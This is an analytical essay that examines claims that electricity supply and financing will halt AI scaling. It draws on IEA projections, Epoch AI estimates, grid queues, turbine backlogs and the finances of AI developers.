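The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes the most widely quoted projections. Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* projects roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 if governments keep to their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

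Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, these totals equal a constant 55 gigawatts in 2025 and 114 gigawatts in 2030. That is growth of about 16% a year, calculated as (1,000/485)<sup>1/5</sup> − 1. Even in 2030, data centres would use only about 3% of the world's electricity. There is no sign of a ceiling here, since the world as a whole can generate another 59 gigawatts.

Growth of 16% a year in data centres' electricity use is harder to reconcile with the growth in chip sales. Much of that electricity goes to ordinary data centres, which run websites and store files, and the IEA expects consumption by AI-focused centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. If chips become 1.28 times as efficient each year, three times the power would run about ten times the computing capacity. Capacity growing 2.5-fold a year would increase nearly a hundredfold over the same period.

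Part of the gap may come from how the two organisations count. The IEA found that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, while the chip figures suggest an increase closer to 100%. Some chips were probably waiting to be installed, and others ran below full power. But even growth of 50% a year would multiply consumption by 7.6 in five years.

So the IEA's central projection implies a marked slowdown. If it is right, and efficiency keeps improving at the old rate, the world's AI computing capacity will grow about 1.6-fold a year to 2030 and take 18 months to double instead of nine. The IEA says bottlenecks in the supply of energy equipment and chips make the faster scenarios less likely, despite booming investment. It also thinks demand could exceed its projection after 2030, once investment has relieved those bottlenecks, so it is describing a limit on how fast AI can grow.

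The leading developers could keep growing through such a slowdown for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, roughly a ninth of the 15 million worldwide in January. A developer whose compute grows fivefold a year while the world's total grows 2.5-fold doubles its share every year. Starting from a ninth, it would own all of the world's AI chips in a little over three years. Well before then, as Epoch AI notes, the total would have to grow faster for that developer's scaling to continue.

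### A gigawatt in one place

A world total also doesn't show where the power is needed. Fifty-nine extra gigawatts spread over every country would be unremarkable, but a company that wants to train a model on one cluster needs a gigawatt or more at a single site by the date the chips arrive.

Sites of that size now exist. The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1, in Memphis, reached 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024. By mid-2026 the site with the most computing capacity was one that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that it has about 700,000 H100 equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and a capital cost of $35 billion. That September the largest operating site was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which used an estimated 946 megawatts for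 the computers alone, or about 1.1 gigawatts with a fifth added for cooling and losses.

New Carlisle offers a check on whether electricity limits training runs today. An H100 can perform about 2×10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second. At 30% of that speed, 700,000 of them would perform about 3.6×10<sup>27</sup> operations in a hundred days, seven times as many as training Grok 4 took. They would finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, in under three days.

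Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, found that AI's power demand was split about equally between training, experiments and inference, so most of it went to uses other than training. Inference can run almost anywhere, since users don't much care where an answer comes from. A shortage of very large sites would therefore affect only part of AI companies' power use, though the wall claim is usually about that part.

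### Waiting for a grid connection

Before a data centre can connect to the grid, the grid operator has to study whether the local lines and substations can carry the load, and often has to build new ones. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects stalled in grid connection queues worldwide, mostly power plants, batteries and large consumers.

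Viewed in isolation, the queues for data centres look alarming. In Britain, 140 proposed schemes could need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), citing the *World Energy Outlook*, reports that planned data centres in some of the main growth markets would also need more power than today's peak if companies built them all.

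Developers won't build all of these projects. The same outlook counts 93 large "AI factories" around the world with a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts, so the British applications alone add up to as much power as all 93. A developer who doesn't know which site will get a connection first has good reason to apply for several, and the IEA says that data centre applications are often for a bigger connection than is needed at the start. Suppose a grid operator can connect 5 gigawatts a year and has applications for 50. The last applicant appears to face a ten-year wait. If four fifths of the applications are speculative and the operator removes them, the wait falls to two years without any new lines.

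Electricity limits how fast AI can grow, and developers can avoid part of that limit by being flexible about when they use power. Operators size a grid for its busiest hours. If a region is short of power for 100 hours a year, a data centre that agrees to cut its demand in those hours does so for only 1.1% of the year, and may be able to connect years earlier. Developers can save a training run's progress and pause it during those hours. The IEA estimates that grid technology and flexible connections could make room for up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts of stalled projects.

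Flexibility is harder for AI data centres because their power demand is unusually erratic. Thousands of chips calculate at the same moment and then wait for each other's results, so demand can swing by more than half of the site's rated capacity within a second. At a 1.1-gigawatt site, that is like a power station of over 500 megawatts switching on and off. Batteries can absorb these swings, and the IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030. The same batteries could also supply part of the site's load when the grid is most strained, if the operator pays for it.

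### Turbines and transformers

Developers who don't want to wait for the grid can generate their own electricity, usually from natural gas. The IEA expects this to provide 15 to 27 gigawatts for data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. That is a quarter to nearly half of the 59-gigawatt increase in average demand, though some of it will be kept in reserve.

The reserve is necessary because turbines break down and need maintenance. A site on the grid can draw on hundreds of other power stations when one fails, but a site that generates its own power has to own the spares. The IEA calculates that such a site needs 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses, so a 1-gigawatt data centre would have to buy 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generators.

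A data centre that generates its own power from gas would also have to wait for turbines. Orders for them rose 70% in 2025. Suppose manufacturers can deliver 100 turbines a year and begin with a year's worth of orders. If customers order 170 a year, the backlog grows from 1 year to 1.7 after one year and 2.4 after two. It stops growing only when manufacturers expand their factories, which they are more likely to do if they believe the boom will last. For this reason, the IEA isn't convinced that on-site generation is a faster way to power data centres at scale. Satellite pictures showed that developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects.

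Transformers, which change the voltage of the supply, are also scarce, and on-site generation does little to reduce the need for them inside the data centre. By 2027 a single server rack the size of a refrigerator could have the peak demand of 65 households. The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold from 2020 to 2025 and should rise another fourfold by 2027, so suppliers have to develop new equipment as well as produce more. Some of the materials come from only a few producers, notably in China. Equipment supply limits how fast capacity can grow, and a trade dispute could almost stop that growth for a year or two, though other countries can build factories too.

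AI developers can pay high prices for power, which will help them get it. At $70 per megawatt-hour, a plausible industrial price, 1.1 gigawatts for a site like New Carlisle would cost about $675 million a year. The site's capital cost, spread over five years, is $7 billion a year. Leaving the chips idle for a year would waste ten times as much as the electricity costs, so a developer could pay double or triple the usual price for power and still come out ahead, which few other buyers of turbines could do.

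### A shortage of memory

Some of the tightest bottlenecks are in chip production rather than electricity. An AI chip needs *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that can feed it data quickly enough, and *advanced packaging*, the process that joins processor and memory into one unit. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI's 2024 study identified these two needs as the main constraints on chip production. The IEA says a shortage of high-bandwidth memory developed over the winter of 2025–26 and will probably last until at least the end of 2027.

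These are rate limits too, since manufacturers can build more factories. They matter to the electricity claim because the tightest limit determines how many chips can run. If the memory makers can supply 20 million chips and the grid can power 30 million, new power plants won't increase the number running. If the grid can power only 10 million, half the chips will go unused.

Chip sales are a fairly good indicator of whether power or chip supply is the tighter limit. If power is, buyers should postpone orders and sales should slow. Sales growth did slow, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since. But most of that slowdown happened early, as the rush for the H100 ended, and Epoch AI finds that any further slowdown since 2024 isn't statistically significant and may be a lull between generations of chips. A long memory shortage also means that buyers still want more chips than the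 industry can make. In late 2026 power was probably delaying many individual sites but not yet limiting the world total.

### Permission to build

All of these projects also need permits, and the IEA describes growing resistance from communities worried about electricity prices and the environment. A refusal is the only limit in this section that can be impossible to overcome with money, gas or time, for example if voters pass a ballot measure that bans large data centres in their county.

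The effect on the field as a whole depends on how far the refusals spread. Suppose opposition blocks a third of planned capacity every year, and developers don't replace it. Each year's new capacity is then two thirds of what it would have been. If the power for new chips is growing 1.95-fold a year, that delays growth by about seven months (ln(1.5)/ln(1.95) is 0.6 years). The growth rate stays the same, but it would fall if the blocked share kept rising, from a third to a half to three quarters, or if national governments joined in.

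Developers can usually go elsewhere, but the easiest places to build will become harder if everyone moves there. Britain's 50 gigawatts of proposals show how quickly a country can fill up, at least on paper. Better technology can't replace consent, even though batteries can replace a bigger power line. Companies can only make the bargain more attractive, for instance by paying the full cost of the grid upgrades they cause. According to the IEA, a large new data centre can lower electricity prices in a region with spare power stations, because it shares the fixed costs.

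### One model, several sites

If no single place can supply 5 gigawatts to train a model, perhaps five places can each supply 1 gigawatt. Each site trains its own copy of the model on a share of the text. The sites then exchange and average their adjustments, and all continue from the same updated model.

The difficult part is exchanging adjustments between sites. If a model has a trillion parameters and each adjustment takes two bytes, every site has to send 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. This takes 16 seconds over a connection that carries 1 terabit a second, and the chips may sit idle during that time. At 100 terabits a second, it takes 0.16 seconds. Developers can also exchange results less often or compress them, though this may make the training worse.

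According to The Decoder, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run in 2030 could draw on 1 to 5 gigawatts at one location, or 2 to 45 gigawatts spread over several. The second range is wide because it depends on how much of the country's power one developer can get and on the network between the sites. Its upper end is about equal to Britain's peak demand.

Reinforcement learning should be easier to spread across sites than pretraining, because much of its compute goes into having the model attempt tasks. A distant site can run thousands of attempts and send back only the text and the grades, which amount to very little data.

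### What forecasters expected and what companies built

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* also contains the most careful calculation of how much power training will need. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the largest run in 2030 will take about 2×10<sup>29</sup> operations. That is some 5,000 times as many as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed about 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected better chips to cut the power required by a factor of four, 8-bit arithmetic by a factor of two and longer training runs by a factor of three, or 24 altogether. The 2030 run would then need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts. This is a little more than Epoch AI thought one location could provide, so it considered spreading the run across several sites. It concluded that fourfold growth could probably continue to the end of the decade, with power and chips as the main obstacles.

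| Forecast | Expected by 2030 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 1 to 5 GW for training at one site | Two sites at about 1.1 GW |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025 | 9 GW for the leading system | About 1.1 GW, a year ahead of the trend |
| Epoch AI and EPRI, 2025 | Over 4 GW for one training run | No known run near 1 GW |
| IEA, April 2025 | 945 TWh for all data centres | Projection raised to about 1,000 TWh |

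*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which drew on more than 500 systems, found that the power needs of the leading system had doubled every year. Counting back at that rate from 9 gigawatts in mid-2030 puts the leading system at 1.1 gigawatts in mid-2027, and New Carlisle reached that level about a year earlier. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reports the Epoch AI and EPRI estimates, which include a rise in American AI capacity from 5 gigawatts to more than 50. If the United States kept half of the world's AI capacity, the worldwide total would be over 100 gigawatts, not far below the IEA's forecast of average power use by all data centres. Capacity always exceeds average use, but the two forecasts can't both be right unless much of the AI capacity stands idle.

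The IEA's forecast of data centre electricity demand in 2030 has changed little. It was 945 terawatt-hours in April 2025, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), 950 a year later and about 1,000 in November 2026. Consumption grew 17% in 2025, as the agency had projected. One year of accuracy is encouraging but is weak evidence for the 2030 forecast, because the slowdown that the IEA expects in AI-focused centres hasn't started.

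The largest publicly known training runs, unlike data centers, have fallen behind their earlier growth trend. Grok 4 came out 28 months after GPT-4 and used about 25 times the compute, which is growth of almost exactly fourfold a year. Had that trend continued, the largest run of December 2026 would have used about 3.5×10<sup>27</sup> operations. The New Carlisle data center could perform that many in a hundred days, but no run of that size is publicly known. Unless a company is keeping one secret, developers have had enough electricity to stay on Epoch AI's trend and have chosen to use it for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers instead.

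### Scoring the claim

The electricity claim passes the mechanism test more clearly than any other wall claim, because anyone can check the gigawatts waiting in a grid queue, the years of backlog at a turbine maker and the dates when sites open.

The IEA passes on scope because it forecasts electricity use, not the progress of AI. The popular claim passes only in part. Every kind of AI needs electricity, so a shortage would affect the whole field. But it would limit only how much compute people have, and Anthropic's 2026 models improved without larger training runs.

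The IEA's projection passes the test of whether a forecast can be checked, since it will be easy to assess in 2031. The popular claim fails because people who say that the grid can't keep up seldom say by when, or what size of data centre would prove them wrong.

Neither the IEA's version of the claim nor the popular one includes an estimate of what a developer would pay to avoid a delay. The IEA partly passes this test because it notes that construction depends on what investors expect to earn. The popular version fails this test as well. The omission matters because companies that spend $35 billion on a site can outbid almost anyone for a turbine.

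The closest past match to this claim is Pesenti's 2019 forecast, in which he mistook a limit on the rate of growth for a limit on size. The power supply probably can't keep doubling every year, but that doesn't mean data centres will stop growing at 1 gigawatt, or at 5.

The present claim is stronger than Pesenti's in one respect. His limit ended as soon as somebody decided to spend more, whereas a turbine factory or a transmission line takes years to build however much the customer offers. A slowdown in the growth of compute before 2030 is therefore quite likely, and it could last for several years. If it comes, it will least affect the developers who have found ways to get more from each watt.

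## The claim that the money will run out

Some AI developers don't earn the money they need to outbid everyone else for turbines. OpenAI spends about twice as much as it takes in, and investors make up the difference. The fifth wall claim is that investors will stop covering such losses before AI can pay for itself.

Scaling could stop for lack of money even while the technology was still improving. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model and earns $3 billion from it, after running costs. The next model is clearly better, but it costs ten times as much and earns only three times as much, so the developer spends $10 billion to earn $9 billion. If the pattern continued, the model after that would cost $100 billion and earn $27 billion, and nobody who expected that return would fund it.

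### When revenue catches up with spending

Investors may still pay for a step that loses money if they expect revenue to catch up later. If a company spends *S* and earns *R* in its first year, and each year spending grows *s*-fold and revenue *r*-fold, revenue catches up after

*t* = ln(*S*/*R*) / ln(*r*/*s*)

years, provided that *r* is larger than *s*. Otherwise it never does. The table follows a company that spends $40 billion and earns $10 billion in year 1.

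| Yearly growth of spending | Yearly growth of revenue | First profitable year | Largest yearly loss | Total losses before then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3-fold | Year 5 | $70 billion | $200 billion |
| 2-fold | 2.5-fold | Year 8 | $303 billion | $1,018 billion |
| 2-fold | 2-fold | Never | Doubles every year | No limit |
| 1.5-fold | 2-fold | Year 6 | $55 billion | $218 billion |

If revenue grows 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the company needs five times as much outside money. If investors were willing to cover losses of $300 billion, the company would survive with threefold growth. With 2.5-fold growth, it would run out of money in year 4, even though it was on course to make a profit eventually.

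Running out of investors' money doesn't necessarily end growth. In year 4 that company planned to spend $320 billion and earned $156 billion. If it cut its spending to $156 billion and kept its customers, it could then increase spending as fast as its revenue grew, so the shortage would only slow its growth. But revenue might not keep growing after such a cut, because customers can move to a competitor that is still spending, and losing them would hurt the company much more than slower growth.

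### What the AI100 panel wrote

The most prominent recent statement of the claim comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The latest panel, which had 12 members and was chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, published *AI Goes Mainstream* on November 10, 2026. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but writes that it is running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

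The panel also concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way." It found that investment in data centres and chips had surpassed earlier booms but had not yet shown an effect in macroeconomic data or companies' returns.

*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's 12 takeaways. One mentions fears of a financial bubble without endorsing them, which falls short of predicting a stall. Another is that few people foresaw where AI would be today, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the current pace lasts, which the panel leaves open.

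The most expensive known training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than a university can afford. But OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and a $1 billion training run would use less than 4% of that. Experiments, salaries and the cost of serving customers strain their budgets much more than the final training run does.

### OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's near-profit

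OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The company lost $1.09 for every dollar it earned, compared with $1.50 a quarter earlier. "Adjusted" leaves out employees' pay in shares. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) puts that pay at $2.6 billion, which would raise the loss to $13.5 billion, or $1.35 per dollar. (An operating loss isn't the same as cash spent, partly because paying people in shares uses no cash.)

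By these numbers, adjusted costs grew 24% in a quarter, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, while revenue grew 49%. At those rates, revenue would catch up with costs in about four quarters, after further losses of roughly $28 billion, which looks easy enough to finance.

But OpenAI's growth may have stopped in the autumn. Its annualized revenue (recent sales extrapolated to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of September. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. If sales stay at that level through December, fourth-quarter revenue will be $12.5 billion. That would be 25% more than in the third quarter, because sales in July and August were lower, but costs have been growing almost as fast. If both kept growing at those rates, revenue would take nearly 40 years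 to catch up with costs, instead of one. Neither figure is a forecast, but the difference between them shows that an investor can learn little from two quarters of accounts about whether revenue will ever catch up.

OpenAI's revenue depends on how it is counted. In September the company gave investors a figure $20 billion higher, and *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that people took the discrepancy as an admission that AI businesses were weaker than their leaders claimed. Axios later reported that the difference was due to accounting, because the higher figure counted sales through partners in full. If a partner sells $100 of AI and keeps $30, a developer can report either $100 of revenue and $30 of costs, or just $70 of revenue. The profit is the same either way, so losses are easier to compare across companies than revenue.

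Anthropic, which counts sales through its cloud partners, reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, as Dina also recounts. It lost about three cents per dollar of revenue, and by its own adjusted measure it made a 15% profit. These results are the best evidence against the claim, because they show a company can train some of the world's strongest models and come close to covering its costs.

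Two things weaken the reassuring evidence from Anthropic's finances. Its quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%, and the revenue it added fell from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Its accounts also show only its own position, so if a data centre's owner rents chips to Anthropic for less than they cost to own, Anthropic looks healthy while the loss appears in the owner's accounts.

OpenAI has covered its losses so far. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had completed a first instalment of $11 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That is about equal to one quarter's adjusted loss. At the same valuation, OpenAI could cover a year of such losses by selling about 3.5% of the company, but at $250 billion it would have to sell 17%. If investors became less hopeful, the money could therefore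 run out quite suddenly, even if OpenAI's spending and earnings did not change.

### Data centres bought on credit

Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) says that the AI build-out could need investment of 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032 (about $1.1 trillion, if this refers to US GDP), and that companies increasingly finance it with forms of debt that hide the risk. Lenders expect payment on fixed dates, while shareholders can wait for a profit.

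To repay $1.1 trillion over five years with a 10% yearly return, the data centres would have to earn about $290 billion a year. After five years of such investment, five sets of payments would be due at once, or about $1.45 trillion a year, on top of the cost of electricity and staff. Buildings last longer than chips, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, it would be many times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which was running at a little under $120 billion a year in the autumn. Google, Microsoft and others also earn money from AI, but their accounts don't show all of it separately.

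Debt makes a disappointment more damaging to the owner, though not necessarily to the technology. An owner might borrow $8 billion at 8% to build a $10 billion data centre, and repay it in five equal annual payments of $2 billion. If the owner earns $2.5 billion a year in rent after running costs, $500 million is left over. If that $2.5 billion falls by a quarter, the owner can't meet the payments and the lenders take the building. They might sell it for $5 billion to a new owner, who can charge much lower rents and still make money, and the chips would keep running throughout.

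Servaas Storm, a Dutch economist, worries about *circular financing*. A chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which then spends it on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports higher sales and the developer gets its chips, but no outside customer has paid for anything. Such a deal can make sense if customers arrive later. If they don't, the chip maker loses its investment and its sales at the same time, so one failure can spread quickly through the industry.

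Delays raise costs because chips lose value while they wait for a building to house them. Constantin reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the US elections of November 2026.

### What customers get for their money

Customers ultimately have to repay all of this, and they will only do so if AI is worth the price to them. The chief economist of Apollo Global, an asset manager, wrote in October that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology and showed no sign of raising productivity growth (reported in Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says*, 2026). He added that mainstream companies were cutting back their AI spending (Moore, 2026, *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms*).

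Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the US Federal Reserve reached a milder conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that AI had only small effects on productivity across the economy, and thought the recent pickup in productivity probably had older causes. But they also found that businesses were adopting AI quickly, and that most still used it lightly or not at all. They did most of their analysis in June, so they would have missed any retreat in the autumn.

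Light use of AI would explain much of the missing effect on productivity. If AI makes people 10% more productive in a tenth of all working hours, productivity across the economy rises by 1%. Over three years, that is a third of a percentage point a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Each company's gain is also hard to see. The Information's *Why Companies Can't Prove Their AI Spending Pays Off* points out that returns take time to show up on an income statement.

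A 1% gain would still be too small to pay for the investment that Brookings describes, because repaying it would take $1.45 trillion a year, or nearly 5% of American GDP. Even if AI companies could charge customers for the entire benefit, they would not cover most of that sum, although foreign customers would pay part of the rest. The optimistic case therefore depends on much wider and deeper use of AI than today's.

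The benefits of AI certainly have room to grow. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, said in November that he had never seen such a gap between what a technology could do and how people were using it (Stanford HAI's *AI’s Future Is Still a Choice*). Storm expects the gap to stay wide, because workers have to supervise AI and repair its mistakes. If a program saves an hour of writing but adds 45 minutes of checking, the customer gains only 15 minutes. More reliable models need less checking, so the trend in capability is a reason to expect the benefits to grow, though they may not grow as fast as the debt.

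Some of the benefit will never reach investors. Stanford HAI's AI Index estimates that generative AI gives American consumers $172 billion a year in *consumer surplus*, the value they receive beyond what they pay. Someone who would pay $50 a month for a chatbot but gets it free has a surplus of $600 a year, while the company pays to run the chatbot and receives nothing from that user. OpenAI started showing advertisements in February 2026 to earn money from such users. By August, advertising was bringing in about $1 billion a year, or 2% of the company's annualized revenue in the autumn.

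### Cheaper models and more use

Falling prices can hurt developers. If a model earns $100 million in its first month, competition halves its price every six months, and customers keep buying the same amount, it will never earn more than about $920 million in total. A developer who spent $1 billion to train it can't recover the money. If customers instead buy three times as much each time the price halves, revenue rises by 50% every six months.

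Costs have to fall too. A developer that charges 10 cents for an answer and spends 6 cents producing it earns 4 cents. If it halves the price without becoming more efficient, it loses a cent on every answer, and greater demand makes the loss larger. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 in favour of a far cheaper model that it considered about as good, which shows how quickly an expensive model can lose its market.

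OpenAI cut prices aggressively in 2026, but demand grew fast enough that revenue still rose by nearly half in the third quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rebound to demand for newer models and business products. Costs grew only half as fast as revenue, which suggests that the extra customers paid at least as much as they cost to serve, though slower growth in research spending could also explain the gap. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, also describes demand for inference as booming. He invests in AI companies and so has a stake in that view, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

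If the AI100 panel is right that longer reasoning will replace larger training runs, developers will face a different financial risk. They pay for training before they know whether anyone wants the model, whereas much of the cost of reasoning arises only when a customer asks a question, and the price they charge can cover it. Someone still has to buy the chips in advance, but the same chips can run whichever model turns out to be popular.

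### Three outcomes that people confuse

"The money will run out" can mean that investors lose money while models keep improving, that training runs stop growing, or that models stop improving. Most of the financial evidence concerns investors. OpenAI's losses, the debt behind data centres and the weak returns outside technology make it more likely that some investors will lose a lot of money.

*The Cost of Abundance* (Hunchfox, 2026), from a little-known blog, makes this forecast explicitly. It predicts $3.8 trillion of AI capital spending from 2023 to 2030, most of it probably unprofitable. Some data centres would sell for well below what they cost to build, but AI would keep running. The total averages about $475 billion a year, less than half of what Brookings thinks the build-out could need, so investors could lose heavily even on a much smaller build-out.

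Training runs may have already stopped growing, but probably not for lack of money, since companies that can raise tens of billions of dollars could pay for larger ones.

The accounts contain no evidence that models have stopped improving. METR's time horizons were doubling faster in the same months that OpenAI's revenue reportedly went flat. A financial crash could slow progress later, though, since developers need compute for experiments as well as for training. Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year and that better methods double what each operation achieves, for a combined gain of tenfold a year. If a crash stopped compute from growing and methods kept improving at the same rate, progress would slow severely but not stop, and the next tenfold gain would take 3.3 years instead of one. Methods would probably improve more slowly too, because researchers would have fewer chips for testing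 them.

### Scoring the claim

The AI100 panel's claim passes the test for mechanism, because anyone can compare investment in AI with the returns that companies report. It also passes on scope, because it is about scaling only, and the panel expects progress to continue by other means. It fails on timing, because "not yet" could describe next year or 2040.

The panel partly meets the standard on deployment economics. It compares spending with returns, which most wall claims never do, and it is right that returns are small so far. But its takeaways don't estimate what customers would pay for better models or how much revenue would be enough. That omission matters more in light of Anthropic's results, which show that a leading developer already comes close to covering its costs.

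The popular version, in which a bubble bursts and AI stops improving, has a plausible mechanism but fails on scope and timing. Its proponents treat investors' losses as a limit on the technology. It also only partly passes on economics, because they usually quote OpenAI's losses and leave out what customers are willing to pay other developers.

The claim most resembles the 1984 "Dark Ages" panel, because Apollo's economist describes something very like the start of Roger Schank's chain of disappointed companies. Pesenti's 2019 forecast was also about money, but today's sceptics ask what the spending brings in as well as what it costs. ALPAC had a stronger economic case than either, because customers already had a better and cheaper alternative.

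A bust now would do more damage to research than the one in the late 1980s, because the leading researchers work for the companies that would run short of money and depend on those companies' chips. But it would also leave behind more useful hardware, since whoever bought a bankrupt company's data centre could run almost any AI model on it, while few people had any use for a secondhand Lisp machine.
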